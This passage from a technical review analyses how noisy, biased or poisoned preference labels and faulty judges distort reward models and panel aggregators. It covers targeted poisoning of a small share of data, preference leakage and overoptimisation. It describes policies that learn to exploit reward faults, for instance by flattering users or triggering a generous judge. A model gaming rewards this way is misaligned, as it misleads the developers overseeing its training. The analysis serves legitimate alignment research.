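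Noise that is independent of the answer and averages zero makes d(s) zero, so it does damage only because the data are limited. Noise spread evenly between −3 and 3 has a variance of 3, so contaminating 30% of labels adds 0.9 to their variance. Fitting p parameters to n labels turns roughly p/n of that added variance into prediction error. For a GAM with 50 parameters and 1,600 answers, this is 50 × 0.9/1,600, or about 0.03. If the clean labels have a standard deviation of 2, R² falls by less than 0.01, which is consistent with the reported result. Ten times as many labels would cut the loss to a tenth.

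If the program clips labels to the scale, the noise no longer averages zero near the ends. A label of 9 can fall by up to 3 points but rise by only 1, so its average after clipping is about 8.67. Clipped noise therefore acts partly like compression, moving extreme labels toward the middle of the scale on average.

**Offsets.** If every contaminated label moves by b points in the same direction, d(s) = b and

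loss of R² = (e · b)² / variance of the clean labels

With half the labels contaminated, a 2-point offset and a standard deviation of 2, R² falls by (0.5 × 2)²/4 = 0.25, from 0.578 to about 0.33. The entire drop occurs because the predictions are exactly one point too high. On these assumptions, the network performs worse than the rescaled mean once about 28% of the labels are contaminated.

The effect of the offsets depends on their direction and size. If a random half of the contaminated labels went up by 2 points and the other half went down by 2, d(s) would be zero and the offsets would behave like noise. "Up to 2 points" could also mean an average offset of 1 point, which would cause a loss of only about 0.06.

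**Compression.** A label y becomes 2 + 0.6y, which pulls it toward 5 by 40% of its distance from 5. The learned reward is then

m(s) − 0.4e · (m(s) − 5)

and, if μ is the average clean label and σ² the variance of the clean labels,

loss of R² = (0.4e)² · [(μ − 5)² + 0.578σ²] / σ²

where 0.578 is the R² on clean labels. If half the labels are contaminated and the clean ones average 7 with a standard deviation of 2, R² falls only to about 0.52. If they average 8 with a standard deviation of 1.5, it falls to about 0.40. The loss is larger in the second case because the labels lie further from 5 and are closer together, so the same procedure moves them more and there is less variance to set against the error.

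### Does the formula match the reported results?

How much the corruption lowers R² depends on how widely the clean labels are spread. In Faustino's post on the hackathon version, the network had an average squared error of 3.06 and an R² of 0.57, which implies a label variance of about 3.06/0.43 = 7.1, or a standard deviation of about 2.7. With a similar spread, the 2-point offset would lower R² to 0.44, and compression would lower it to 0.53 if the labels averaged 7. Neither result is below 0.40, so the formula would leave part of the reported drop unexplained.

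The later study used other personas and answers, so its labels may have been closer together. A 2-point offset would bring R² below 0.40 only if the labels' standard deviation were under about 2.4, which is quite possible. Compression would lower R² that far only if the labels' average were about two standard deviations from the middle of the scale, which is less usual. Personas that gave most answers a 7, 8 or 9 would produce such labels.

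Another uncertainty is whether the test labels were clean. The formula assumes that they were. If the researchers contaminated the test labels as well, an offset would have a different effect:

R² = 0.578 · σ² / (σ² + b² · e · (1 − e))

Predicting one point too high on average would then no longer hurt the aggregator's test performance, since the test labels would be too high as well. The offset would hurt performance only because the aggregator can't predict which labels it affects.

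The reported results fit clean test labels better than contaminated ones. If the test labels were contaminated, a 2-point offset on half the labels would bring R² below 0.40 only if the clean labels had a standard deviation under 1.5, while noise on 30% of the labels would leave R² above 0.50 only if that standard deviation were over 2.4. The same labels can't meet both conditions. If the test labels were clean, any standard deviation under about 2.4 would be compatible with both results. This inference assumes that the offset was a full 2 points in one direction and that the noise was spread evenly. The project's public code should show the settings, the spread of the labels and how the test set was treated, so it is worth checking before using the exact figures.

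### How contaminated test labels hide the damage

A developer usually has only one set of labels and holds some of it back for testing. If the set is contaminated, so is the test. The example of a 2-point offset on half the labels shows the consequence, again with a standard deviation of 2 for the clean labels:

| Labels used for the test | R² of the fitted network | R² of the rescaled mean |
|---|---|---|
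| Clean | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Contaminated in the same way | 0.46 | 0.20 |

(The second column assumes that the rescaled mean has the right average level on clean labels.) The mean predicts what the raters wanted better than the network does, but the network would look much better to the developer. With enough data, this kind of test always favours fitting, because fitting finds the function with the smallest error on labels contaminated in the same way.

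### Two explanations for the same labels

Even a cleverer fitting rule cannot, in general, recognise the bad labels and discount them, because corrupted labels of one preference can look exactly like clean labels of another.

In an invented dataset, every rater thinks short answers deserve an 8 and long answers a 6, but a fault in the rating software turns half of the 6s into 10s. The labels for long answers are now split evenly between 6 and 10, with an average of 8. In a second invented dataset, no labels are corrupted. Every rater gives short answers an 8, while half of them give long answers a 10 and the other half a 6.

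The two datasets contain the same numbers, but the reward should put short answers two points ahead in the first, while a tie is the correct average of what people wanted in the second. Any rule that computes a reward from the data alone gives the same reward in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. This is an identification problem, meaning that even unlimited data would fit two explanations that call for different answers. To choose between them, the developer needs information from outside the dataset, such as a record of how the rating software behaved.

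When raters have different preferences, corrupted labels are hard to distinguish from real disagreement. If thirteen of the study's personas give an answer an 8 and the child gives it a 3, the 3 could be a mistake or a fair report that a ten-year-old would find the answer dull. Sprejer and colleagues mention but did not study robust losses, which reduce the influence of labels far from the prediction. A robust loss would discount the child's 3 whether or not it was a mistake.

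Such losses help when the bad labels are far from all the honest ones, but they help much less with a 2-point offset. Minimising the absolute error, for example, makes the aggregator learn the median label instead of the average. Suppose the clean labels have a standard deviation of 2, the judges' scores explain 57.8% of their variance, and the remaining variation is normally distributed. If 30% of labels are 2 points too high, the average rises by 0.60 and the median by 0.53. If half are too high, both rise by exactly 1 point. The median can't remove the offset because it is too close in size to the ordinary disagreement between raters.

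The curves from the hackathon version are ambiguous in the same way. Faustino's post plots how the GAM's prediction changes as one judge's score rises, averaged over the other judges' scores. The prediction rises steadily with the scores for relevance, reasoning, conciseness and style, but the lines for harmlessness, privacy and bias are flat or wavy. Section 4 gave benign explanations for this, such as a shortage of dangerous answers. But a flat line would also appear if raters cared about harm and contamination had cancelled out that preference in the labels.

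### Why extra judges don't settle the matter

When judges are faulty, a developer can compare several scores for the same answer. The geometric median that Acharya and colleagues propose relies on having several scores, and it protects only those scores, not the preference labels. In the main experiment of Sprejer and colleagues, each answer has only one label, so a developer can't check it against another.

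A developer who flags labels that contradict the judges is assuming that the judges are more reliable than the labels. For example, the developer might suspect a label of 1 on an answer that ten judges gave nearly full marks. But the reason for fitting an aggregator was to use the labels to correct the judges. If the judges share a bias, this check would flag accurate labels and keep the ones with the same bias.

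Separating quality from bias without labels has its own identification problem, which *From Many Voices to One* lists as one of its two main technical challenges. The paper handles it by assuming a particular structure for the links between the judges. A small set of human ratings can be used to check whether the method has picked the right hidden factor as quality (section 4), but if those ratings are biased toward longer answers, the check will confirm the wrong factor.

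Good labels can help a great deal. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. The models accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but rejected less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. Nearly all of them erred in the same direction, so voting could do little to correct the errors. A correction fitted to human labels had a maximum error of 1.2%, compared with 2.8% for the best voting method.

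The labels supplied information that the 14 judges lacked, and bad labels would supply errors in the same way. Suppose 600 of 1,000 pieces of feedback are correct. A judge that accepts 96% of correct feedback and 75% of incorrect feedback would accept 876 pieces. A correction fitted to sound labels can bring that estimate down to 600. If careless raters had marked half of the incorrect feedback as correct, 800 pieces would be labeled correct and the corrected estimate would also be 800, which would still look like an improvement on the judge's 876.

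### Contamination that changes the order of answers

The loss of R² in the study may exaggerate the harm to a trained policy, although this is inferred from the formulas rather than measured. Independent noise leaves the learned reward unchanged on average. A constant offset adds the same amount to every reward. Compressing a share e of the labels multiplies m(s) by 1 − 0.4e and adds a constant, which brings the rewards closer together but keeps them in order. As the first two sections explained, GRPO's scaling within each group of answers cancels both the offset and the compression.

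A bias toward one type of answer is different. In the next example, clean labels average 7 with a standard deviation of 2, and a quarter of answers are long. One short answer deserves a 7.0, and a long answer to the same prompt deserves a 6.5. The last row adds 2 points to half the labels on long answers and leaves the other labels unchanged. It assumes that the conciseness judge's scores show exactly which answers are long.

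| Contamination | Reward for short answer | Reward for long answer | R² on clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0.58 |
| Noise on half the labels | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0.58 |
| Offset of +2 on half the labels | 8.0 | 7.5 | 0.33 |
| Compression of half the labels | 6.6 | 6.2 | 0.52 |
| +2 on half the labels of long answers | 7.0 | 7.5 | 0.52 |

Only the contamination in the last row reverses the order. It affects one label in eight and lowers R² as little as compression does, to two decimal places, but it would teach a policy to write longer answers. The general offset lowers R² four times as much but would teach the policy nothing false. A developer who used R² to decide which of the two to worry about would wrongly choose the offset.

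Flipped labels need a closer look, because their effect depends on which labels flip. If a random share e of labels changes from y to 10 − y, the learned reward is

(1 − 2e) · m(s) + 10e

With 30% of labels flipped, this is 0.4 · m(s) + 3. In the example above, R² on clean labels would fall to about 0.01, but all the answers would still be in the right order. The gaps between them would shrink to 40% of their proper size, so random errors from fitting limited data would cause more ranking mistakes. With 50% of labels flipped, the labels contain no information about preferences, and beyond that the order reverses.

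This partly answers Faustino's question of whether one person's bad preferences could poison the aggregator. If one of fourteen equally represented people always rates backwards, e is 1/14, and the learned reward keeps about 86% of every gap. An aggregator fitted to that person alone would learn the exact reverse of everyone else's preferences.

Bad labels are more worrying when they all fall on one type of answer, because their effect then depends on their share of the labels for that type. A set of 1,600 ordinary answers might include one or two dangerous ones, according to the estimate in Section 4. If there were two and both had a label of 10, only 0.125% of the dataset would be contaminated, but every label that could teach the aggregator to penalise such answers would be wrong. Heavy smoothing might keep these labels from bending the harmlessness curve the wrong way, but it would also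 keep two correct labels from bending it the right way.

### The limit set by the judges' scores

A fitted aggregator's only input is the ten judge scores, not the answer itself, so it can't learn a corruption that none of those scores reflect. This limit follows from the formula for the learned reward, in which the error d(s) depends only on the scores, but no experiment with a panel seems to have tested it.

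Suppose raters add 2 points to every answer that recommends a certain brand of painkiller, and one answer in ten recommends it. None of the ten rubrics mentions brands. If answers with the brand get the same judge scores as answers without it, the average bonus is 0.2 points for every combination of scores. The aggregator therefore adds 0.2 to every reward, and the policy gains nothing by mentioning the brand. A reward model trained on the text itself, however, could learn to reward the brand name.

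The protection is only partial when a judge's scores are correlated with the corruption, even if the judge's rubric doesn't mention it. Suppose raters add 2 points to every answer that flatters the user, and 30% of answers with high helpfulness scores are flattering, compared with 10% of the rest. The average bonus is then 0.6 points for the first group and 0.2 for the second, so the aggregator will overvalue a high helpfulness score by 0.4 points. Any answer with a high helpfulness score gets this excess reward, even if it doesn't flatter, while a flattering answer with a low score does not. If flattery itself raises the helpfulness judge's score, the policy has an incentive to flatter.

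If corrupted labels favour long answers, the aggregator can learn nearly all of that bias, because one of the ten judges scores conciseness, which is very close to measuring length. The bias shows up clearly in the relation between that judge's scores and the labels. Similarly, if the labels favour dangerous answers, the aggregator can use the harmlessness judge's scores to identify and reward them.

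The same limit applies to honest preferences. If no judge's scores reflect the child persona's taste for fun, the aggregator cannot learn it from any number of clean labels. A developer could add an eleventh judge to measure whatever is missing. With a judge for flattery, the aggregator could learn to penalise flattery if the raters disliked it, or to reward it in full if the labels were corrupted in its favour.

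## How much corrupted preference data does it take to do harm?

The harm depends on how the errors are spread as well as on how many there are. In experiments with random flips, reward models and policies usually lose a few points when 20% of the labels are flipped and much more at 40%. If the wrong labels all concern one subject, simple arithmetic shows that 4% of a dataset can be enough to reverse what a model learns about that subject. Most of the measurements come from systems that take the answers themselves as input, so they apply only partly to an aggregator whose only input is judge scores.

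### Where bad labels come from

Ordinary disagreement and carelessness are the largest source of corrupted preference data. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) lists published noise rates for preference labels of 19% to 37% for crowd workers, 15% to about 41% for language models that label by written principles, and 21% to 37% for reward models. Later papers, such as *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), often cite it for a typical rate of 20% to 40%.

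These rates may include honest disagreement, which is hard to distinguish from error (section 5). Errors alone can produce a lot of disagreement, since two raters who each independently misjudge 20% of comparisons disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of them.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated label noise with Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that contradict a model's confident predictions. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. Many of the flagged labels are probably sincere choices between answers of similar quality, because if nearly half of SHP's labels were wrong, the dataset would contain almost no information. UltraFeedback's low figure shows that GPT-4's scores follow a predictable pattern, but the labels could still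 be poor, since the scores would also be predictable if GPT-4 always overrated long answers.

A shared preference for longer answers is the best-documented bias of this kind. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained a standard reward model, based on Gemma-2B-it, on 40,000 comparisons. They tested it on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answers are deliberately longer and better formatted. The rewards had a correlation of 0.488 with length, and the model picked the better answer only 33.6% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. On the easy part, it picked the better answer 76.4% of the time. Duan and colleagues attribute the bias to both biased labels and the model's own tendency to rely on easy cues, but the test can't separate the two. Raters who like flattery would bias a reward model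 in the same way.

Labels from a language model also reflect that model's preferences. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when the judge is related to the model that produced the training data. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on answers by GPT-4o and another on answers by Gemini 1.5, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 judge the two copies against each other. Each judge's "student" is the copy trained on its answers. The leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If the students were equally good, the measured score of 23.6% would mean that each wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does.

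| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect was almost absent for the pair GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 with Mistral students. It was also much weaker, at 5.2%, when the large models supplied only preferences between pairs of answers, which is the case closest to preference labels. The score rose with the share of synthetic data in the training set, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which the effect disappeared.

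Leakage scores measure bias in evaluation, not errors in a reward model. But a developer may use a judge to look for those errors, and a judge related to the labeling model will tend to approve of habits learned from that model's labels. Asking the judge whether an answer came from its student model doesn't help, because the judges did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained for the task, however, identified the source of 82.4% of answers.

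Deliberate poisoning usually involves a much smaller share of the data. In *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), altering 3% of preference pairs raised the rate of a targeted behaviour by less than 1 percentage point in some models and by more than 80 in another. The effect grew roughly with the logarithm of the altered share.

### What random flips do

Gao and colleagues ran an early systematic experiment on language models. Their policy was T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model that had to summarise Reddit posts and reply helpfully in a dialogue. A larger model served as the true reward, so the researchers knew which answer in each pair was better and could corrupt between 5% and 50% of the labels. They trained the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They then counted how often the trained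 policy's answers beat those of the starting model.

Below 30% noise, raising the share of bad labels by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the policy at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%, where the labels were random.

The reason for the steeper loss is that flips weaken a preference in proportion, while the amount of data needed to detect it grows much faster. Section 5 showed that flipping a share e of ratings shrinks every gap in reward by a factor of 1 − 2e. Wang and colleagues prove the matching result for comparisons. If a share p of raters prefer one answer, a standard reward model learns p′ in its place, where

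p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e) · (p − ½)

Detecting a weak preference with the same confidence takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels:

| Labels flipped | Preference that remains | Labels needed, compared with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

A dataset of fixed size can tolerate a few corrupted rows, but its useful signal shrinks quickly as more rows are corrupted. In another early result, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), DPO's accuracy in predicting preferences fell from 63.63% with no added flips to 55.23% with 40% of the preference labels flipped, a loss of about three fifths of its advantage over random guessing.

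The experiments by Wang and colleagues used newer models and tested reward models as well as DPO. They added flips to two datasets, HH (dialogues) and TL;DR (summaries). Each reward model picked the best of 20 answers from a fine-tuned model, and GPT-5 compared its pick with that model's default answer. For DPO, GPT-5 compared the trained policy's answer with the fine-tuned model's. These are the win rates for standard training:

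| Method, model and dataset | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama-3.2-3B, HH | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Reward model, Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Reward model, Qwen-3-1.7B, HH | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Reward model, Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| DPO, Llama-3.2-3B, HH | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| DPO, Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
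| DPO, Qwen-3-1.7B, HH | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| DPO, Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

The reward models lost 4.4 points on average when the first 20% of preferences were flipped, and another 10.1 when the next 20% were flipped. DPO lost 7.1 and then 10.0 points. With Qwen on HH and 40% of preferences flipped, the reward model's pick was worse than the default answer more often than not.

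Wang and colleagues point out that the original labels already contain mistakes, so the first column isn't clean data. If 25% of them were wrong, flipping 20% of all labels would bring the error rate to 35%, and flipping 40% would bring it to 45%, because some flips correct existing errors. The experiment would then measure the harm from the added errors but not from the original 25%.

Scores fell in all eight rows at 20% corruption, though sometimes only slightly. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a similar result for training on problems with checkable answers, which uses no preferences. Noise of 20% to 30% measurably reduced performance, and no level of noise was safe. Loss functions that correct for noise can recover part of the lost performance, but in an experiment in *CleanRM* (2026), extra clean labels did little once noise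 reached 20%.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise. One flipped labels with a fixed probability, another flipped close calls more often, and the last added random errors to each answer's reward. At the same rate, all three did similar damage, so the researchers concluded that the damage depends on the rate of noise and not its type. But none of the three favoured long answers, a certain subject or anything else about the content, so the conclusion doesn't extend to a bias that raters share.

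An experiment by Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, seems at first to show that consistent errors are harmless too. They fitted a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B to HelpSteer2, whose labels record how much better one answer is on a scale from −3 to 3. They corrupted a share of the labels, either by replacing them with random values or by moving them one step, and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

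| Labels changed | Replaced at random | Moved one step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

Replacing labels at random corrupts the data less than flipping the same share of them, because many of the new labels are correct by chance. Randomly replacing 75% of labels preserves about as much of the preference signal as flipping 37.5%.

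Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-step changes "systematic" and compare them to the errors of an annotator who always overstates or always understates preferences. In the experiment, however, each label moved up or down with equal probability, so the errors cancelled. A single step also can't turn a preference for one answer into a preference for the other, since a 1 becomes 0 or 2. The last column is good evidence that errors cancel when they have no consistent direction, but the experiment didn't include a rater who moves every label toward the longer answer.

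Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons, 50 of them about drug interactions. In each of these 50, the rater prefers an answer that warns about the interaction to one that doesn't. A fault then flips 40 of the 50 labels and leaves the other 950 unchanged. The next table compares this with random flips across the whole dataset. The last column gives ln(p′ / (1 − p′)), which is how much more reward a Bradley–Terry model would learn to give the answer with the warning if it treated drug interactions separately.

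| Corruption | Correct labels overall | Correct labels on drug interactions | Learned lead for the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 flips at random | 960 of 1,000 | about 48 of 50 | +3.2 |
| 300 flips at random | 700 of 1,000 | about 35 of 50 | +0.8 |
| 40 flips on drug interactions | 960 of 1,000 | 10 of 50 | −1.4 |

The 300 random flips are more than seven times as many as the 40 concentrated ones, but they leave the warning ahead. If each label in the dataset flips with a probability of 30%, the chance that more than half of the 50 labels flip is about one in a thousand. More data would reduce this chance further, because the share of flipped labels on each subject would tend to be closer to 30%. More data would not help with the concentrated fault, since ten times as many labels would mean 400 wrong ones out of 500.

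The reversal barely lowers overall accuracy. A reward model that has learned it, and is otherwise perfect, still agrees with 95% of clean labels. If the developer's test set has the same fault, the reversed model scores higher than a model with the correct preference, agreeing with 990 labels out of 1,000 instead of 960.

A less one-sided preference takes even fewer errors to reverse. If raters had preferred the warning in 35 of the 50 comparisons, flipping 11 of those 35 labels, or 1.1% of the dataset, would create a 26 to 24 majority against it. Random flips, in contrast, reverse a preference on average only if they affect more than half of the labels, however close the preference is.

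A small reversed lead can do as much harm as a large one under GRPO, which divides by the spread of rewards within each group. If the answers to a prompt differ only in whether they include the warning, those without it get the same advantage from a lead of 0.1 as from a lead of 1.4. A slim, accidental majority in the labels can therefore train the policy to leave out the warning consistently.

The same arithmetic helps explain the poisoning results. If 3% of labels were flipped at random, each preference would keep 94% of its strength, and few tests would detect the difference. The large effects in some models came from changes that all pushed in the same direction. Judges that share a taste for length also push in one direction, in every comparison where one answer is longer.

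### From text to judge scores

Aggregators should resist random flips better than text-based reward models in one respect. A language model with billions of parameters can memorise individual wrong labels, whereas a weighted sum of ten judges' scores has only 11 parameters and must average over them. But aggregators may have far fewer labels. Afsharrad and colleagues had 8,677 training comparisons, and Sprejer and colleagues had about 1,600 scored answers. By the rule of thumb above, 1,600 labels are equivalent to at most about 256 clean ones if 30% are flipped, and about 64 if 40% are flipped. Sixty-four labels are probably still enough to fit a weighted sum, but the smallest of the study's neural networks had 385 parameters.

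Pan and colleagues provide the closest measured analogue. They trained a small three-layer network on flipped labels, using a frozen reward model's embedding of each answer as input. On PKU-SafeRLHF, ordinary training gave an R² of 0.642 on clean test labels, while a method that leaves out suspicious labels gave 0.772. When each network was used as the reward for training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the second produced a safer policy, but it scored only 0.018, 0.051 and 0.026 higher on three safety benchmarks with scales from 0 to 1.

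The errors suggest why the gap in R² was so much larger. The labels were 0 or 1, and the ordinary network missed them by 0.273 on average, with a typical error of 0.298. These figures can be this close only if most predictions missed by a similar amount, which would happen if the flips had pulled them all toward the middle. That would lower R² but leave GRPO's updates the same (see section 5). Alternatively, the safety benchmarks may not have been sensitive enough to show a larger gap. The analogy with a panel is also loose, because such a representation contains much more information about an answer than ten scores do.

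An aggregator takes only the judges' scores as input, so it might not learn the reversed preference about drug interactions. If answers with the warning get higher scores for truthfulness and harmlessness, as better answers on other subjects do, the fit treats the 50 comparisons like the other 950. Only 4% of its labels are then wrong, and the aggregator still scores answers with the warning higher.

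But the outcome could also be worse than with a text-based model. Suppose the 50 comparisons are the only ones in which the two answers differ in harmlessness, because all the other prompts are safe. The weight for harmlessness then depends only on these 50 labels, and flipping 40 of them makes it negative. A text-based reward model might confine the error to drug interactions, but the aggregator can't, so it would penalise harmlessness on every subject. For a panel, the share of bad labels in the whole dataset therefore matters less than their share among the few labels that determine each judge's weight.

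Leakage could distort those weights as well. If a model from the same family as one of the judges supplies the preference labels, that judge's scores will probably match the labels more closely than its accuracy warrants. Fitting would then give that judge extra weight, and a test on labels from the same source would seem to confirm the weighting. Li and colleagues' measurements suggest that the risk is greatest when the judge and labeler are the same model, but nobody seems to have measured the effect on a fitted panel.

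## What happens when a model is trained against the panel?

Training a policy against the panel changes which answers the panel has to score. The policy learns to write more of the answers that earn high rewards, whether they are good or the panel overrates them. As training goes on, the panel therefore overrates answers more often and underrates them less often. Sprejer and colleagues measured R² on one fixed set of answers, so their results describe the panel before training changes the answers it scores.

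### The overoptimisation curve

Overoptimisation is the stage at which the measured reward still rises while true quality falls. The classic measurement of it comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, to represent true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy against one of the small models and tracked both scores. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell.

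They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy as it is, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

Here a measures how quickly true quality improves at first, and b measures how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25. Best-of-n has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so this means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fitted at 60,000.

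Larger reward models and more labels gave better gold scores. A stronger KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

The 2022 study used models from the GPT-3 era, but researchers have continued to use its curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the study's reinforcement-learning formula to methods that, like DPO, have no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the 2022 study as its closest predecessor, but notes that the earlier study found no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

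### One generous judge in ten

Even a rare fault in one judge can affect selection, because a larger set of answers is more likely to include one that triggers it. For example, if one judge on a panel of ten gives full marks to 1% of answers regardless of quality, the chance that a set of n answers contains at least one of these is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 8% for eight answers, 47% for 64 and 95% for 300.

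Whether such an answer wins depends on the aggregator. For example, nine judges might give a false answer scores of 2.6, 2.7 and so on up to 3.4, while the truthfulness judge, which should give it 0.8, gives it 4.0. The best sound answer in the set gets 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.4 from the ten judges.

| | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer, scored correctly | 2.78 | 2.95 | 0.8 |
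| False answer with the faulty full mark | 3.10 | 3.05 | 2.6 |
| Best sound answer | 3.05 | 3.00 | 2.8 |

The false answer wins under both the mean and the median. A faulty full mark raises the mean by (4 − deserved score)/10, which is 0.32 here. A sound answer with a mean above 3.10 would still have won. The median rises by only 0.10, because the faulty score moves the middle of the sorted list up by one place, but that is enough because the sound answer was only 0.05 ahead.

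The minimum rises by far the most, from 0.8 to 2.6, but the false answer still loses. A full mark from the truthfulness judge can't raise the minimum above the lowest of the other nine scores, so the reward is the same as if that judge were not on the panel. If the other nine judges had all given the false answer more than 2.8, it would have won under this rule too. That could easily happen on a panel where no other rubric covers truth.

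How close the answers' scores are matters as much as the rule. Suppose the mean scores of 64 answers are normally distributed around 2.5, and the faulty judge raises an average answer from 2.50 to 2.65. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the best of the other answers will score about 3.2 and the raised answer will lose. If it is 0.05, the best of the others will score about 2.62 and the raised answer will win. A small fault therefore has more influence when the policy's answers have become alike.

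Best-of-n can only pick from what the starting model writes. Reinforcement learning can also make the overrated answers more frequent, provided that something in their text sets off the fault. (If the judge errs purely at random, there is nothing to learn.) For the objective in section 1, which subtracts β times the KL divergence from the average reward, Zhang and colleagues restate a known solution. The best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

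starting probability · e^(reward/β)

If answers with the trigger make up 1% of the starting model's output and receive 0.15 more reward than otherwise equal answers, their share under the best policy is 4% for β = 0.1, 17% for β = 0.05 and 95% for β = 0.02. The same fault in a judge can therefore have a small effect or dominate the policy's output, depending on how hard the developer optimises.

### Why R² misses such faults

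The generous judge barely affects R². If every faulty mark raised the mean by 0.32, as it did for the false answer, the increase would be 0.8 on the labels' 10-point scale. With a label variance of 4, R² would fall by about 0.01 × 0.8²/4 = 0.0016. In a test on 400 answers, about four would be affected.

R² also counts every test answer equally, whereas training gives more weight to high-reward answers. Suppose the starting model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β = 0.1. By the formula above, 63% of the trained policy's answers come from the starting model's top tenth by reward, and 0.7% from its bottom half. An aggregator could score the whole bottom half wrongly, which would greatly lower R², with little effect on the trained policy.

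Zhang and colleagues build their theory on this exponential weighting. In their calculations, a reward that ranks the best 10% of answers correctly soon gives nearly optimal results, even if it gets the rest wrong. A reward that reverses the order of the best answers can look acceptable while the policy is close to its starting point and then collapse.

Their experiments at Scale AI (2025) tested the idea with rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a checklist for each prompt, and in the improved version it also compared pairs of excellent answers and added criteria that told them apart. GPT-4.1-mini applied the checklists while GRPO trained Qwen3-8B-Base. These are the results for checklists written from the prompt alone and for those refined with four varied pairs:

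| | Prompt alone | Refined |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer picked, strong answers | 40.3% | 47.9% |
| Better answer picked, weaker answers | 66.2% | 69.8% |
| Policy's win rate on health prompts | 21.7% | 34.4% |
| Policy's HealthBench score | 0.300 | 0.351 |

The first two rows count ties as errors, so their values can fall below 50%. Accuracy improved about twice as much on the strong answers as on the weaker ones, and in longer runs quality began to decline later. This fits the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy on the strong answers, because accuracy also rose on the weaker ones. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. The researchers chose this setup to remove any mismatch in preferences, but it makes the win rates a poor measure of what people would prefer.

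The distribution of the errors also matters. Gao and colleagues show that if the reward is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, true quality always rises with the reward, but more slowly. If the noise and the quality have equal variance, each extra point of reward brings half a point of quality. Such noise gives a poor R² and a disappointing policy, but it can't produce the fall in their curve. A rare, large error that a policy can reproduce reliably can cause that fall while barely changing R².

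Two findings from real judges support this distrust of fixed tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, reports that a checklist judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on the benchmark RewardBench but trained better policies. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a study of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts in which a judge was much less useful for picking the best of four answers than the overall correlation between its scores and the labels suggested. Much of that correlation came from differences between prompts, the same weakness section 2 described for R².

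### Ensembles of reward models

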